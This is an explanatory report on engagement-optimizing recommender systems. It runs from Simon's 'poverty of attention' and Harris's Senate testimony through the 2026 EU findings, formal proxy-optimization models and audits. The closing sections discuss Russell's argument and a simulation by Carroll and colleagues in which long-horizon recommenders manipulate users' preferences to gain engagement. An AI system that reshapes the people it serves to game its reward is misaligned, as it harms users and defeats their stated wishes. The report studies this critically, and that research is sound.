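# Attention Scarcity and the Case Against Recommender Systems That Optimize for Engagement

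## What is the poverty of attention, and how did it become a charge against recommender systems?

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items, such as posts or videos, for each user. Facebook, Instagram, YouTube and TikTok all use one to choose what a person sees next, and all sell advertisers access to that person's attention. The market in which firms compete for people's limited attention, usually to sell it on in this way, is called the attention economy. Firms in it commonly tune their recommenders to raise engagement, which means recorded user behaviour such as clicks, likes, comments, shares and watch time. Engagement is much easier to measure than whether someone is glad to have spent the evening on a feed, so it serves as a proxy, which is a measurable quantity that a system optimizes in place of what people want from it.

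Critics argue that the substitution works against users. Tristan Harris, a former design ethicist at Google and co-founder of the non-profit Center for Humane Technology, made this argument to the US Senate in 2019. That same year, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, used recommenders in his book *Human Compatible* as an early example of a machine that pursues the wrong objective. Jonathan Stray, a researcher at Berkeley, has built and tested alternatives. They all start from the scarcity of attention that the economist Herbert Simon described in 1971.

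### Simon's argument

Simon, who won the Nobel prize in economics in 1978, was writing about offices in his essay "Designing Organizations for an Information-Rich World". In a passage that the economics blog Conversable Economist reprints, he starts with a pair of rabbits that his neighbours had bought for their daughter. He reasons that a world rich in rabbits is poor in lettuce, because rabbits eat lettuce. Information similarly consumes the attention of the people who receive it. He concludes that "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention" and a need to allocate attention among the many sources that could use it up. The poverty is relative, because people have as many waking hours as they ever had but more things now compete for them.

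Simon then argued that most of the burden of information falls on the people who receive it. If one official spends ten hours writing a report and a thousand colleagues each spend half an hour reading it, the reading takes five hundred hours in total. An organisation that counts only the writing time will produce too much. Simon's own example, quoted in *Useful thoughts on attention and information overload from 1971* (Caulfield, 2018), was a Foreign Office whose teletype machines fell behind whenever a lot was happening in the world. The ministry replaced them with much faster line printers, and apparently nobody asked whether the Foreign Minister and the other readers could read all the extra material.

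Simon concluded from this that a system, whether a computer or a new department, reduces the demand on everyone else's attention only if it absorbs more information "previously received by others" than it puts out. He wanted designers to ask first how much information the system allows the organisation to withhold from its members, whereas they would normally begin with the information it will supply. *Information and Attention* (Little, 2025) takes up this question.

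Two discussants replied to Simon at the time. The political scientist Karl Deutsch objected that attention involves more than focusing on something. A person also has to recognise it, track it, interpret it, choose and carry out a response, and learn from the result, and much of this depends on memory. Deutsch therefore wanted some redundancy in an organisation's channels, so that a single bottleneck could not eliminate something important. The economist Martin Shubik pointed out that the best information system need not be the one that processes the most data, and that one can easily swindle unwary shareholders by sending them financial details they do not understand. Simon thought that common sense protected ordinary people from the worst of their information environment, and he recalled his father's rule never to sign anything in the presence of a salesman.

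### How a recommender works

A large platform holds far more items than it can show to anyone, and its recommender usually reduces them in three steps.

The first step uses quick, rough methods to gather hundreds or thousands of candidates that might suit the user, such as recent posts from accounts the user follows, videos similar to ones the user finished, and items popular with people who have a similar history. The system drops everything else without examining it closely.

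In the second step, a statistical model trained on records of past behaviour predicts how this user would respond to each candidate. For example, it estimates the separate probabilities that the user will like a post and comment on it, and the number of seconds the user will spend on it.

The third step ranks. The system combines the predictions into one score per item, often as a weighted sum:

score(user, item) = w₁ · P(like) + w₂ · P(comment) + w₃ · P(share) + w₄ · (expected watch time)

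The company chooses the weights w. The system sorts the candidates by score, applies further rules against, for example, showing five posts from one account in a row or showing material that breaks the platform's policies, and displays the top of the list. It then records what the user does, and those records train the next version of the model.

The company builds its idea of a good feed into the weights. Suppose the model gives a holiday photograph a 10% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a comment, and gives a political provocation a 4% chance of a like and a 3% chance of a comment. If likes and comments both carry a weight of 1, the photograph scores higher, 0.11 to 0.07. If the company raises the weight on comments to 15, the provocation scores higher, 0.49 to 0.25, even though neither the user nor the posts have changed. The system has no information about whether the user would rather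 have seen the photograph, except what the user's behaviour reveals.

Like the system Simon called for, a recommender system examines an enormous amount of material and passes on very little of it. But Simon thought an information system should reduce the time a manager must spend receiving information, while a recommender tuned for watch time scores better when the user spends more time. Because the supply of videos is practically endless, such a recommender can withhold all but a tiny fraction of them and still fill every free hour the user has.

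The wording of Simon's condition covers this case. A spam filter saves attention because it takes in messages the user would otherwise have had to read. So does a recommender that picks the ten most important posts from accounts the user follows, provided the user then stops. A feed of videos by strangers is different, because the user was never going to see most of them. Withholding those videos saves no attention, and showing a few hundred of them takes up more. Whether a recommender saves attention therefore depends on what it filters and what its owner rewards, not only on how much it filters.

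The organisation Simon described also had a reason to save its members' time, because it paid for that time. An advertising-funded platform sells time that belongs to its users, so they, rather than the platform, lose whatever time it takes up.

### Harris's testimony

Harris built his case on this conflict of interest. In his published statement to the Senate Commerce Committee, he said he had learned about persuasion as a child magician, then at Stanford's Persuasive Technology Lab, and then at Google, which bought his company in 2011. He said a magician needs only to know the audience's weaknesses, not to be cleverer than the audience.

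Harris argued that attention is limited and that companies funded by advertising always want more of it. In his view, a company that does not take attention will lose it to one that does, and once the easy methods are in general use, companies can gain more only by exploiting a deeper human weakness. He called the result a "race to the bottom of the brain stem".

In his telling, the race began with the interface. Pulling down a screen to refresh it works like pulling the lever of a slot machine, because it only sometimes delivers a reward. Infinite scroll, in which a page never ends, removes a reader's cue to stop. Counts of followers and likes then gave people a reason to seek attention from one another, so users helped keep each other online.

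Competition then moved to prediction. Harris called a platform's model of each user a "voodoo doll", made from that person's clicks, likes and views. He said YouTube pricks the doll with millions of videos to find the one that will keep the person watching. In plain terms, this is the second step of the recommender described above. He also compared the user's position to playing chess against Garry Kasparov, with the machine too many moves ahead. This is a much stronger claim, because a chess player chooses moves for their effect on the rest of the game, while predicting a user's next response takes no planning. Whether recommenders plan in this way matters greatly to Russell's version of the case. Harris came close to that version when he said that there are two ways to control behaviour: to predict people better, or to make them simpler and so easier to predict.

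Platforms answer such criticism by saying that they give people what they want and that users are free to leave. Harris replied that this treats the two sides as equals, when users have only self-control against a thousand engineers with detailed records on two billion people. He thought the relationship was more like that of a client with a lawyer, a patient with a therapist or a penitent with a priest, in which one party knows the other's secrets. The law often imposes a fiduciary duty in such relationships, an obligation to put the client's interests ahead of one's own, and Harris wanted lawmakers to impose one on platforms. Since a priest who sold access to the confession booth could hardly claim to serve the penitent, he concluded that the advertising model would have to go wherever it profits from such knowledge.

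The proposal is attractive, but the comparison with lawyers obscures a difficulty. Clients tell their lawyers what they want, while a platform mostly has to infer what its users want, and engagement is the evidence it has most of. A duty to serve users' interests would forbid a company from knowingly exploiting users, but it would not give the company a way to measure those interests.

Harris and the Center called the combined damage "human downgrading". The term covers harm to attention spans, civility, mental health, child development, productivity, critical thinking, relationships and democracy, which they see as one system of harms that reinforce each other. In their account, for instance, shorter attention spans favour shorter messages, short messages on complicated subjects anger half of their readers, and anger spreads. The label is memorable, but the idea is hard to test as a single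 hypothesis because each link in the chain is a separate causal claim, and evidence for one gives little support to the others.

The evidence in the testimony consists of claims as Harris made them in 2019, and it varies a lot in quality. Several concern what YouTube recommended. He said that recommendations drove 70% of the site's traffic, a figure he connected with Neal Mohan, then its product chief; that girls who played videos about dieting received recommendations for videos about anorexia; and that the site had recommended the conspiracy broadcaster Alex Jones 15 billion times. The source linked for the last figure is a post on Twitter. Viewers of a Moon-landing video received recommendations for flat-Earth videos "hundreds of millions" of times according to the main statement, and "millions" according to the summary attached to it. Counts of recommendations also leave open how many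 people watched, and what watching did to them. (Later research on YouTube and extremism has been able to look at this more directly.)

Other examples are about users more than algorithms. Harris reported that each word of moral outrage raises a tweet's retweet rate by 17%, and that false news spreads six times faster than true news. Both figures measure what people share with each other. They support his argument by giving a reason to expect that a system rewarded for sharing will favour outrage, but they do not show a recommender doing so. His broadest claim was that high depressive symptoms among teenage girls had risen by 170% between 2010 and 2017. That trend fits his account and many others, and cannot by itself separate the effect of ranking from the effects of smartphones, social media without ranking, or something else.

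### From scarcity to harm

The argument goes from the scarcity of attention to competition for it, and from competition to harm, but competition does not necessarily cause harm. Appetite is also finite, and restaurants compete for it, generally to the benefit of people who eat out. If users returned most readily to whatever informed or cheered them, a firm that wanted their attention would have to inform or cheer them, and would have to try harder as attention became scarcer.

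Simon had noticed something similar. He used to suggest that friends work out what the *New York Times* cost them, including the time they spent reading it. The total alarmed them, but they did not cancel their subscriptions. "Perhaps the benefits still outweigh the costs", he remarked. The newspaper also sold its readers' attention to advertisers, as platforms do, so the advertising model cannot fully explain the harm.

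The "perhaps" is fair, though, because Simon was inferring his friends' wishes from their behaviour. Economists call a want inferred this way a revealed preference. A subscription is a fairly considered choice, renewed once or twice a year by someone with time to think, while a swipe to the next video takes less than a second. Harris described a viewer who sits down to YouTube determined that this time will be different, and who two hours later thinks "I can't believe I did that again". That viewer's stated preference, what they say they want when asked, contradicts the revealed one, but a system trained on watch time records only a success.

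So the argument needs a further premise, that what holds attention differs from what deserves it, and differs systematically enough for competition to widen the gap. Harris supplied this premise through his account of human weakness. Simon trusted people to keep their defences up and to put off signing until the salesman had left. Harris thought that people now carry the sales pitch with them on their phones, in apps whose designers have studied which defences fail. Which of them is right is an empirical question, and the answer may well differ between an adult reading the news and a thirteen-year-old on a phone at midnight.

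"Deserves" is also ambiguous. It can mean what users themselves would choose on reflection, in which case one can test the premise by asking them, or it can mean what is good for the public. Harris used it in both senses. The first sense covers the viewer who regrets two lost hours, but not somebody who enjoys conspiracy videos and would say so if asked. Harris's complaint about such videos was largely that other people have to live with the results, such as parents whose children share a school with the unvaccinated. That harm may be serious, but it falls on third parties, and a recommender that causes it could still be giving its user what they would choose on reflection. The charge that engagement works against the people who use a platform therefore depends entirely on the first sense.

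### The European Commission's findings

Harris asked the Senate for rules, but in 2026 the most direct official challenge to engagement-based design came from the European Union, under its Digital Services Act. The law requires very large platforms to assess the risks of their design, including the design of their recommenders, and to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against those risks. It does not create a fiduciary duty. The European Commission enforces the law and can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

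The European Commission's finding against Meta, announced on 10 July 2026, mainly concerns the interface. According to *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (European Commission, 2026), Meta did not adequately assess how infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and highly personalised recommendations affect users' physical and mental wellbeing. The Commission alleges that these features put the brain into "autopilot mode" and contribute to compulsive use, and that Meta ignored available information about how much time minors spend on the two services at night. It wants Meta to turn off autoplay and infinite scroll by default, introduce effective screen-time breaks and make its recommender less focused on engagement.

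Meta replied that the findings ignore the steps it has already taken. In a statement reported in ABC News' *EU demands Facebook and Instagram dismantle design features it calls addictive* (2026), the company pointed to its Teen Accounts, which let parents block Instagram at night and cap daily use at 15 minutes. The Commission had already considered such tools. It held that users can easily dismiss the time limits, including those that apply to teenagers by default, and that parental controls work only for parents with the skill and time to use them. The dispute is therefore mainly about whether the safeguards reduce the time people spend online. The Commission's findings were preliminary, and Meta had the right to inspect the file and respond before any decision. Some lawyers doubt the legal basis. Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026) described it as contestable and the decision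 as better understood in strategic and symbolic terms.

The European Commission's preliminary finding against TikTok, dated 6 November 2026, concerns the recommender itself. In *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*, the Commission alleges that the more a user interacts with one type of content, the more of it the feed supplies, and that this becomes harmful when the content concerns sadness, isolation or body image. Martin (2026) reports in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* that investigators deliberately looked at videos that were legal and within TikTok's own rules. A single clip about what someone eats in a day may be innocuous, but the alleged damage comes from hundreds of them in a row. Officials said they had analysed around 20,000 videos with the help of psychologists and psychiatrists, and described the case as the first in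 which EU regulators had directly challenged a major platform's engagement-based recommendation system.

TikTok called the findings "fundamentally inaccurate" and said they distort both its platform's architecture and its commitment to safety, according to Chan (2026), in *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules*. But the company had already conceded part of the mechanism in its own risk report for 2025, which Isola (2026) examined in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* TikTok acknowledged there that recommendations based on past engagement may narrow what a user sees, and that repeated viewing may harm wellbeing even when every video complies with the rules. It rated the risk remaining after its safeguards as "Medium". Isola objects that TikTok supported this rating with figures on the removal of prohibited videos. Those figures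 don't measure whether its main safeguard, which it calls dispersion, works, because dispersion is meant to break up runs of similar videos that are permitted.

TikTok may have better evidence. Martin cites a Bloomberg report that the company had kept about 10% of its users as a control group that did not receive its changes against repeated exposure. Comparing that group with other users could show what effect the changes had. The Commission maintains that dispersion is ineffective, that refreshing the feed helps only briefly and that the "not interested" button stops working after a while. It keeps its test methods secret so that platforms cannot game them, but this also prevents outsiders from checking the results. This finding, too, was preliminary when announced, and TikTok could contest the evidence before a final decision.

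The Commission wants TikTok to base recommendations on what users explicitly say they want and to stop relying on how long they watch. The KIDS Act, a related proposal from September 2026, would forbid platforms from relying solely on engagement signals when they recommend content to children. Harris's argument needed the premise that what users ask for differs from what they watch, and these changes can help users only to the extent that this premise is true.

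## Why can maximizing engagement work against the user?

People often watch things they would never have asked for. This is also true of television, so it does not by itself make a feed bad. It becomes a problem when a company measures what people want by what they watch, and builds a system that strongly favors whatever keeps them watching.

Economists call this problem Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart: a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth imagines a university department that judges its research by counting publications. At first, a higher count means more good research. But time is limited, and staff who aim at the count stop caring about originality and send journals variations of the same paper. The count keeps rising while the research gets worse. Proxy optimization means pushing up a proxy, such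 as the publication count, instead of pursuing the goal it stands for.

Platforms have good reason to use proxies such as watch time. The 2025 review *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good* explains that a goal such as entertaining people is too general to determine which post a particular user should see next. Watch time can determine that, and among ordinary posts it is a fair guide to which ones are good. But a post can also hold someone's attention because it is hard to stop watching. A system that picks the top hundred posts out of a million by watch time will pick many that are merely hard to stop watching.

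In *Aligning Recommender Systems as Cause Area* (2019), Vendrov and Nixon described engagement maximization as an existing alignment problem. Alignment means getting a system to serve its users' values, which they understood as what users would want with more information and time to think. They wrote that thousands of engineers were working to raise metrics "only weakly correlated with what users care about". They also argued that work on recommenders would help align far more capable AI, because both problems require learning from scarce human feedback and withstanding manipulation, and because researchers would quickly find out which ideas failed when recommenders had billions of users.

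Vendrov and Nixon estimated that people spend 100 million user-years on these services every year. They calculated that if better alignment improved that time by 1%, the gain would equal a million years of healthy life annually. They had little confidence in the figure, and in 2021 they added a note saying that the evidence of concrete harm from recommenders was "quite weak and speculative". Their essay gives a reason to expect misalignment but does not measure the resulting harm.

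### What scarcity adds

Goodhart's law would apply even if people had unlimited time. An invented example shows what Simon's poverty of attention adds to it. Suppose a user has a free hour, divided into six ten-minute blocks, and each block is worth 1 unit if spent on something else, such as sleep or a book. Feed A gives 3 units in each of two blocks, and then the user leaves. Feed B gives 3 units in the first block and 0.8 in each of the next five, which the user scrolls through automatically.

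| | Feed A | Feed B |
|---|---|---|
| Time on the feed | 20 minutes | 60 minutes |
| Value from the feed | 6 | 7 |
| Value of the time left over | 4 | 0 |
| Total | 10 | 7 |

B scores higher than A on the feed alone, 7 to 6, but A scores higher when the time left over is also counted, 10 to 7. B's user would have done better to stop after the first block, for a total of 8.

Everything on feed B has some value, and its user could honestly report enjoying every block. The conflict comes from the other things the user could have done. B is the better feed whenever a block spent elsewhere is worth less than a quarter of a unit, as it is for a passenger stuck on a delayed train with nothing else to do. A recommender that maximizes time spent always picks B, because its records contain nothing about the value of the user's time elsewhere.

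### Impulse and deliberation

The example does not explain why anyone would scroll through five blocks that are worth less than the alternative. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) explains this by dividing the user into an impulsive self and a deliberate self. The platform in their model aims to make users happy but can observe only what they do, so the problems that arise do not depend on advertising.

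Three quantities describe content. Value, v, is the average benefit of an item to the deliberate self. Span, q, is the probability that the deliberate self still wants more after each item. "Moreishness", p, is the probability that an item appeals to the impulsive self, in which case the user goes on to the next one without deciding to. A fourth quantity, W, is what the user could have gained elsewhere in the time an item takes.

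A session then has two parts. Until the deliberate self has had enough, the user gains v − W per item, for an average of 1/(1 − q) items. After that, further items bring no benefit and cost W each, but the user stays for as long as the impulsive self keeps reaching for one more, which on average lasts p/(1 − p) items. Adding the parts gives:

expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

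If the expected utility is negative, the deliberate self does not open the app. The table shows this calculation for content with v = 3 and W = 1.

| Content | q | p | Average session | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.5 | 0 | 2 items | 4 |
| Greater span | 0.75 | 0 | 4 items | 8 |
| More moreish | 0.5 | 0.67 | 4 items | 2 |
| More moreish still | 0.5 | 0.8 | 6 items | 0 |
| Beyond the limit | 0.5 | 0.85 | 0 items | 0 |

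Greater span and greater moreishness both double the average session from two items to four, but greater span doubles the user's utility while greater moreishness halves it. A platform that looks only at average session length cannot distinguish these cases. If it keeps adding moreishness, engagement rises until the user gets nothing from the visit. Slightly beyond that point, the user quits "cold turkey", and the company would see one of its most engaged users suddenly leave.

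Kleinberg and his co-authors also prove that if the content that maximizes engagement is strictly worse for the user than the best available content, then it either is more moreish or has greater span and lower value. For example, a long series of instructional videos has greater span and lower value than one short video that would have been enough. The series keeps people watching without exploiting any impulse.

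Kleinberg and colleagues also give conditions under which maximizing engagement is nearly harmless. Suppose moreishness never exceeds a small number α and the value of all content lies within β of some common value v₀. Then the user loses at most 2βT + α(v₀ + β)/(1 − α), where T is the expected session length under the content that is best for the user. This loss approaches zero as α and β do. They compare such content to salad, which a party host can safely keep refilling, and moreish content to potato chips, which guests may finish while hoping the host will take the bowl away. Some moreishness can be good for users if the content that appeals to impulse is also more enjoyable.

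The model is more favorable to platforms than Harris's account. Its deliberate self correctly predicts how a visit will go and stays away if the visit is not worth it, so on average nobody ends up worse off than they would be without the platform. The harm is that users miss out on a better feed. Harris's viewer is wrongly sure that this time on YouTube will be different, and so can end up worse off than without the platform. The model also assumes that past viewing doesn't change tastes, and it treats the deliberate self's preferences as the person's real ones. Someone who thinks an hour of silly videos needs no justification might reject that last assumption.

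### Objectives that leave something out

Time is only one of the things an engagement target omits. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) study the general case in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. They describe the world by L attributes that a person cares about and give a machine an objective that covers only J of them. More of any attribute is better, but each uses some of a shared resource. The machine improves its objective step by step, without accounting for the omitted attributes.

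They first prove that if this process settles down, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value. If an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the machine could lower it and use the freed resource to improve an attribute included in its objective, so the process would not have settled.

Their example is a recommender whose designer cares about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Total utility is the sum of these four values. Their squares can add up to at most 100, which represents the limits on the user's attention and on screen space. The recommender's objective, however, includes only ad revenue and engagement quality.

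Suppose, using invented numbers, that a chronological feed scores 1 on revenue, 1 on engagement quality, 7 on diversity and 7 on well-being, for a total of 16. As the system shifts resources toward revenue and engagement quality, the two attributes in its objective, the total rises to 20, when all four score 5. It then falls to about 14, when diversity and well-being reach zero. A company that tested the system only while the total was rising would conclude that its proxy worked.

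The main theorem goes further, showing that optimizing an incomplete objective will eventually push the person's utility below any given level, however low, provided that at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough. The theorem holds exactly when, for every utility level, the states that satisfy the resource limit and reach that level form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, this means that any large enough change to the world is either impossible or undesirable.

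Neth objects that the result depends heavily on the proviso. Suppose the chronological feed had been poor, scoring 3 on everything for a total of 12. Optimization would still improve the total to about 14, because diversity and well-being cannot drop below zero. The closed-and-bounded condition also excludes every case where things can only get so bad, although proxies plainly fail in such cases too. Neth proposes a different condition, that some omitted feature starts above its minimum and that every possible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than the starting state. When this condition holds, fully optimizing the proxy leaves people worse off than before, but only by a limited amount. Whether a real feed meets this condition depends on how good people's feeds were before the ranking began.

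Limited attention partly fits the theorem's assumptions. An hour on a feed is an hour less for sleep or friends, so time is a shared resource in the sense the theorem requires. Places at the top of a feed are also scarce, and Wojtowicz, Jain and Vincent (2024) point out in *Push and Pull* that content an advertiser or influencer pushes into view tends to displace things the user would have preferred. But accuracy doesn't have to compete with engagement for users' time, since a true post takes no longer to read than a false one. The loss of time is also limited, because hours of sleep can't fall below zero, and users can close the app long before they reach that point.

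Companies also revise their objectives, whereas the theorem concerns a fixed one. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that a designer can achieve steady improvement by continually updating the objective to cover whatever currently matters most, as long as the machine wastes nothing and changes the world no faster than the designer can react.

The "human" in the theorem is the designer, who counts advertising revenue as a good in itself. The theorem therefore describes a company that wants a good feed but cannot fully specify one. A company that wants only revenue can fully specify its objective, so the theorem does not apply to it. Its conflict with users is the conflict of interest that Harris described.

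### The Twitter audit

These models show that what engages users can differ from what they want, but they don't show that this happens in practice. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) tested this on Twitter, now called X, in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American users. For each user, they collected the first ten posts that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown and the ten newest posts from accounts the user followed. The second set is a reverse-chronological feed, which researchers often use as a baseline because it reflects the user's own choice of whom to follow. Participants saw the posts in random order and answered questions about each one, including whether they wanted Twitter to show them posts like it.

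Milli and colleagues found that posts from the engagement ranking expressed more anger (0.47 SD) and more hostility toward the other political side (0.24 SD). SD stands for standard deviation, a measure of spread, and by convention a difference of 0.2 SD is small and 0.5 SD is medium. Readers felt worse about the other side after reading these posts (−0.17 SD). They also felt angrier, sadder and more anxious, but a little happier (0.12 SD).

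Users rated the engagement ranking's posts slightly higher overall than those in the chronological feed (0.06 SD), but rated its political posts lower (−0.18 SD). Earlier experiments at Twitter had found that people spend more time on the site with the engagement ranking. Revealed preference therefore favoured the engagement ranking, while stated preference favoured it only slightly overall and favoured the chronological feed for political posts.

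This supports the critics on politics but not the broader claim that the algorithm fills feeds with things people do not want. On the whole, users liked its choices at least as much as the alternative. The survey also does not test the claim about lost time, because respondents reported what they wanted to see when they used Twitter, not whether they would rather have been doing something else. A user of feed B in the example above could say they wanted every post and still have lost most of the evening.

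Milli and colleagues also simulated a remedy. They re-ranked the roughly twenty posts each person had rated and kept the ten that person most wanted. This selection was less angry and less hostile than the engagement ranking, but almost entirely because it dropped posts from the other political side, including those that attacked the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common as before. Someone worried about a divided public may not count this as progress, even though it gives users what they say they want, so the harm to users and the harm to everyone else can call for different remedies.

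The simulation had only twenty posts to choose from, half of them picked for engagement, so it may have lacked civil posts from the other side that people would have welcomed. When the researchers broke ties in favour of less hostile posts, hostility toward the other side fell as well, and readers saw no more posts from their own side. The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general, and the audit recorded each person's feed at only one moment.

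### Later evidence on what people want

*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, August 2026) helps to explain where the gap comes from. The researchers asked 715 American users of X about their personal values, such as caring, tradition and security. They then measured which values appeared in posts from the accounts each person followed, and which of those posts the algorithm promoted. People tended to follow accounts that expressed their values, but the algorithm somewhat favored posts from those accounts that expressed values they ranked lower. Users' values correlated at 0.30 with the posts of accounts they followed and at −0.15 with the algorithm's promotion of those posts, on a scale where 1 means two rankings of values match perfectly and −1 means one reverses the other.

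The mismatch was much larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a repeat of the study the figure for Republicans was slightly positive. Epstein and colleagues suggest replies are the cause. The posts people liked and reposted matched their values fairly well, but the posts they replied to matched much less. For Democrats, the posts they replied to went slightly against their values. People often reply to argue. Replies made up only 6.8% of recorded engagement, but X's published code gives a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like.

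If this is right, the problem lies more in how a company weights different kinds of engagement than in engagement itself. An algorithm that learned mainly from likes and reposts might serve people's values fairly well. But the researchers did not test the mechanism by experiment, and their records of individual behaviour cover only 961 likes, reposts and replies from 149 people.

Other work from 2026 makes it harder to assume that people's stated preferences are their true ones and that their behaviour distorts them. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) found that young adults who said they wanted high-quality news often engaged with unreliable sources. When these participants built a feed for an imaginary person, they judged it more satisfying than one built for engagement. But the study had only 20 participants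 and excluded people whose behaviour matched their stated wishes, so it illustrates how the gap feels to those who have it but cannot show how common it is.

Park (2026), in *When Exposure Is Not Attention*, examined six months of records from a news app with 1,583 user profiles. The topics people had selected as interests predicted their clicks better than chance, but accounted for only some of them. Many clicks came through headlines, search and other routes outside the recommendations. A mismatch between stated interests and clicks can therefore reflect breaking news or habit rather than the recommender. A click in these records shows only that someone opened an article, not that they read it.

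People may also not know what to ask for. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation*, Popowski, Wu and colleagues (2026) had 400 people describe their ideal feed in writing. Some then answered questions from an AI interviewer, which raised cases they had overlooked, such as how much sarcasm they would tolerate in a humorous feed. The others received similar guidance in writing and revised their descriptions alone. Of those interviewed, 48% preferred the new feed to the one built from their first description, and 29% preferred the old one. Those who revised alone were split about evenly. The European Commission wants TikTok to follow users' explicitly stated preferences, but a user's first answer may also be a poor proxy for what they want.

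## Do recommender systems change what people want?

Stuart Russell drops the assumption, made so far in this report, that users' wants are fixed. If recommendations can change what people want, a system can also raise engagement by making its users easier to please, and their satisfaction is then weak evidence that it serves them.

### Russell's argument

Russell makes the argument in *Human Compatible*, in a passage that zdgroff (2021), a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes in *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?* Recommenders typically aim to maximize click-through, the probability that a user clicks on an item shown. Russell thinks a system can get more clicks by changing "the user's preferences so that they become more predictable" than by just showing people things they already like to click on, because it can then supply items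 the user is almost certain to click on. He adds that people with more extreme political views tend to be more predictable. He concludes that an algorithm that learns from reward will learn to modify its environment, here the user's mind, and will push people toward the extremes. He counts the resurgence of fascism among the consequences, and potentially the end of NATO and the European Union. Harris's remark to the Senate about making people simpler rests on the same idea.

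Recommender systems can more easily engage users whose preferences are predictable. Someone who wants football on some evenings and cooking on others, with no pattern, will ignore about half of what the system recommends, whichever topic it picks. Someone who always wants football will ignore very little. But people can have predictable tastes without having extreme politics, so the claim that the two are linked needs its own evidence.

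The passage conflates three claims: recommendations influence people, as newspapers and friends also do; the training objective rewards a system for changing its users; and the systems now in use have learned to do so. The third is the strongest, and it doesn't follow from the other two. Recommendations could influence people a great deal even if no system had learned to exploit that influence, and the objective could reward manipulation that no system has yet discovered.

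### Why the planning horizon matters

A preference shift is a change in what the user wants that results from what the recommender shows. Whether training rewards such a shift depends on how far ahead the system looks. In an invented case with ten rounds of recommendations, a system that serves the user's current tastes gets 0.6 clicks a round, or 6 in all. If it instead begins with three rounds of content that the user likes less but that changes their tastes, it gets 0.4 clicks in each of those rounds and 0.9 in each of the remaining seven, for a total of 7.5.

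A myopic system looks only at the next response, so it compares 0.6 with 0.4 and serves current tastes. A system trained by long-horizon optimization chooses items for their effect on total future reward, so it compares 6 with 7.5 and changes the user's tastes. The two strategies earn the same reward over five rounds, so a system that planned only four rounds ahead would also leave the user's tastes alone.

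A myopic system can still shift preferences as a side effect. Suppose that angry political videos get 0.65 clicks today, slightly more than anything else, and that people who watch them gradually come to want more of them. The myopic system shows the videos only because they get the most clicks today, but the user may end up with the same tastes as under a system that planned the change. Shortening a system's horizon therefore removes the reward for changing people but doesn't stop their preferences from drifting.

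### The simulation by Carroll and colleagues

Carroll, Dragan, Russell and Hadfield-Menell studied this incentive in a simulation in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022). Their model represents a user's tastes at time t as a list of numbers, uₜ, and each item as a list x of the same length. The item's value to the user is the dot product uₜ · x, which is higher the better the item suits their tastes. At each step the recommender offers a small selection, and the user picks from it, usually choosing something they value highly. The user's tastes may then change.

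A real platform has records only of what it offered and what people picked, so the researchers trained a neural network to infer a user's tastes at the next step from those records. They trained it to infer tastes that made the user's actual next choice likely. A company can then use the network as a simulated user to forecast what a new recommender would do to people before deploying it. The recommender makes an offer, the company samples the simulated user's choice, adds both to the history, and repeats.

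A forecast does not show whether a shift is bad, since people's tastes also change for good reasons. Carroll and colleagues did not try to define good shifts. They chose two baselines that they considered reasonably safe: the tastes a user started with, and the tastes the same user would have developed with a recommender that picked items at random. They called changes under the random recommender "natural preference shifts". Their penalized objective then counts what the user watches three times over:

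objective = value under current tastes + ν₁ · (value under initial tastes) + ν₂ · (value under random-feed tastes)

The weights ν₁ and ν₂ set how much the baselines count, and all three terms counted equally in the experiments. A recommender scores poorly on this objective if its users love what they watch only because the recommender has changed what they want.

The simulated users' tastes varied in one dimension, like directions on a compass. All users started with similar tastes, and the researchers made choices less erratic in two other regions of taste, so that a recommender could get more engagement by moving users there. This builds Russell's premise about predictability into the simulation. The table gives the total value of users' choices, measured first by their tastes at the time and then by the two baselines.

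| Recommender | Current tastes | Initial tastes | Random-feed tastes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Myopic, penalized | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long-horizon, penalized | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-horizon system earned 31% more engagement than the myopic one, but its selections had no value when judged by users' initial tastes. It drove nearly everyone's tastes into one region. The myopic system pushed people the same way, though less strongly. With the penalty, the long-horizon system stayed much closer to both baselines. The researchers describe the loss of engagement as slight, but its size depends on the comparison. The penalized system's engagement of 5.28 is about 8% below that of the ordinary myopic system and almost 30% below that of the unpenalized long-horizon one. A company that already profits from long-horizon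 optimization would give up a lot by adding the penalty.

The penalty still worked when the team trained recommenders on the neural network's imitation of users, as a company would have to. But the imitation overestimated the combined score of the unpenalized long-horizon system, putting it at 7.17 when the true figure was 3.36. A company that relied on such forecasts would have underestimated how much users' preferences would shift under the system it most needed to worry about, even though the forecasts still ranked the penalized system far ahead.

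No real users took part. The simulation requires access to people's true tastes, which nobody can observe in life, and the researchers chose a setting in which a long-horizon system would act on its incentive. The results therefore support the claim that training can reward changing people, and show that a standard learning method will learn to do so when it can. They do not show whether real people's tastes are so easy to change. CITRIS, a University of California research institute, said the work revealed that "certain recommender systems try to manipulate user preferences", but this is true only of the simulated systems.

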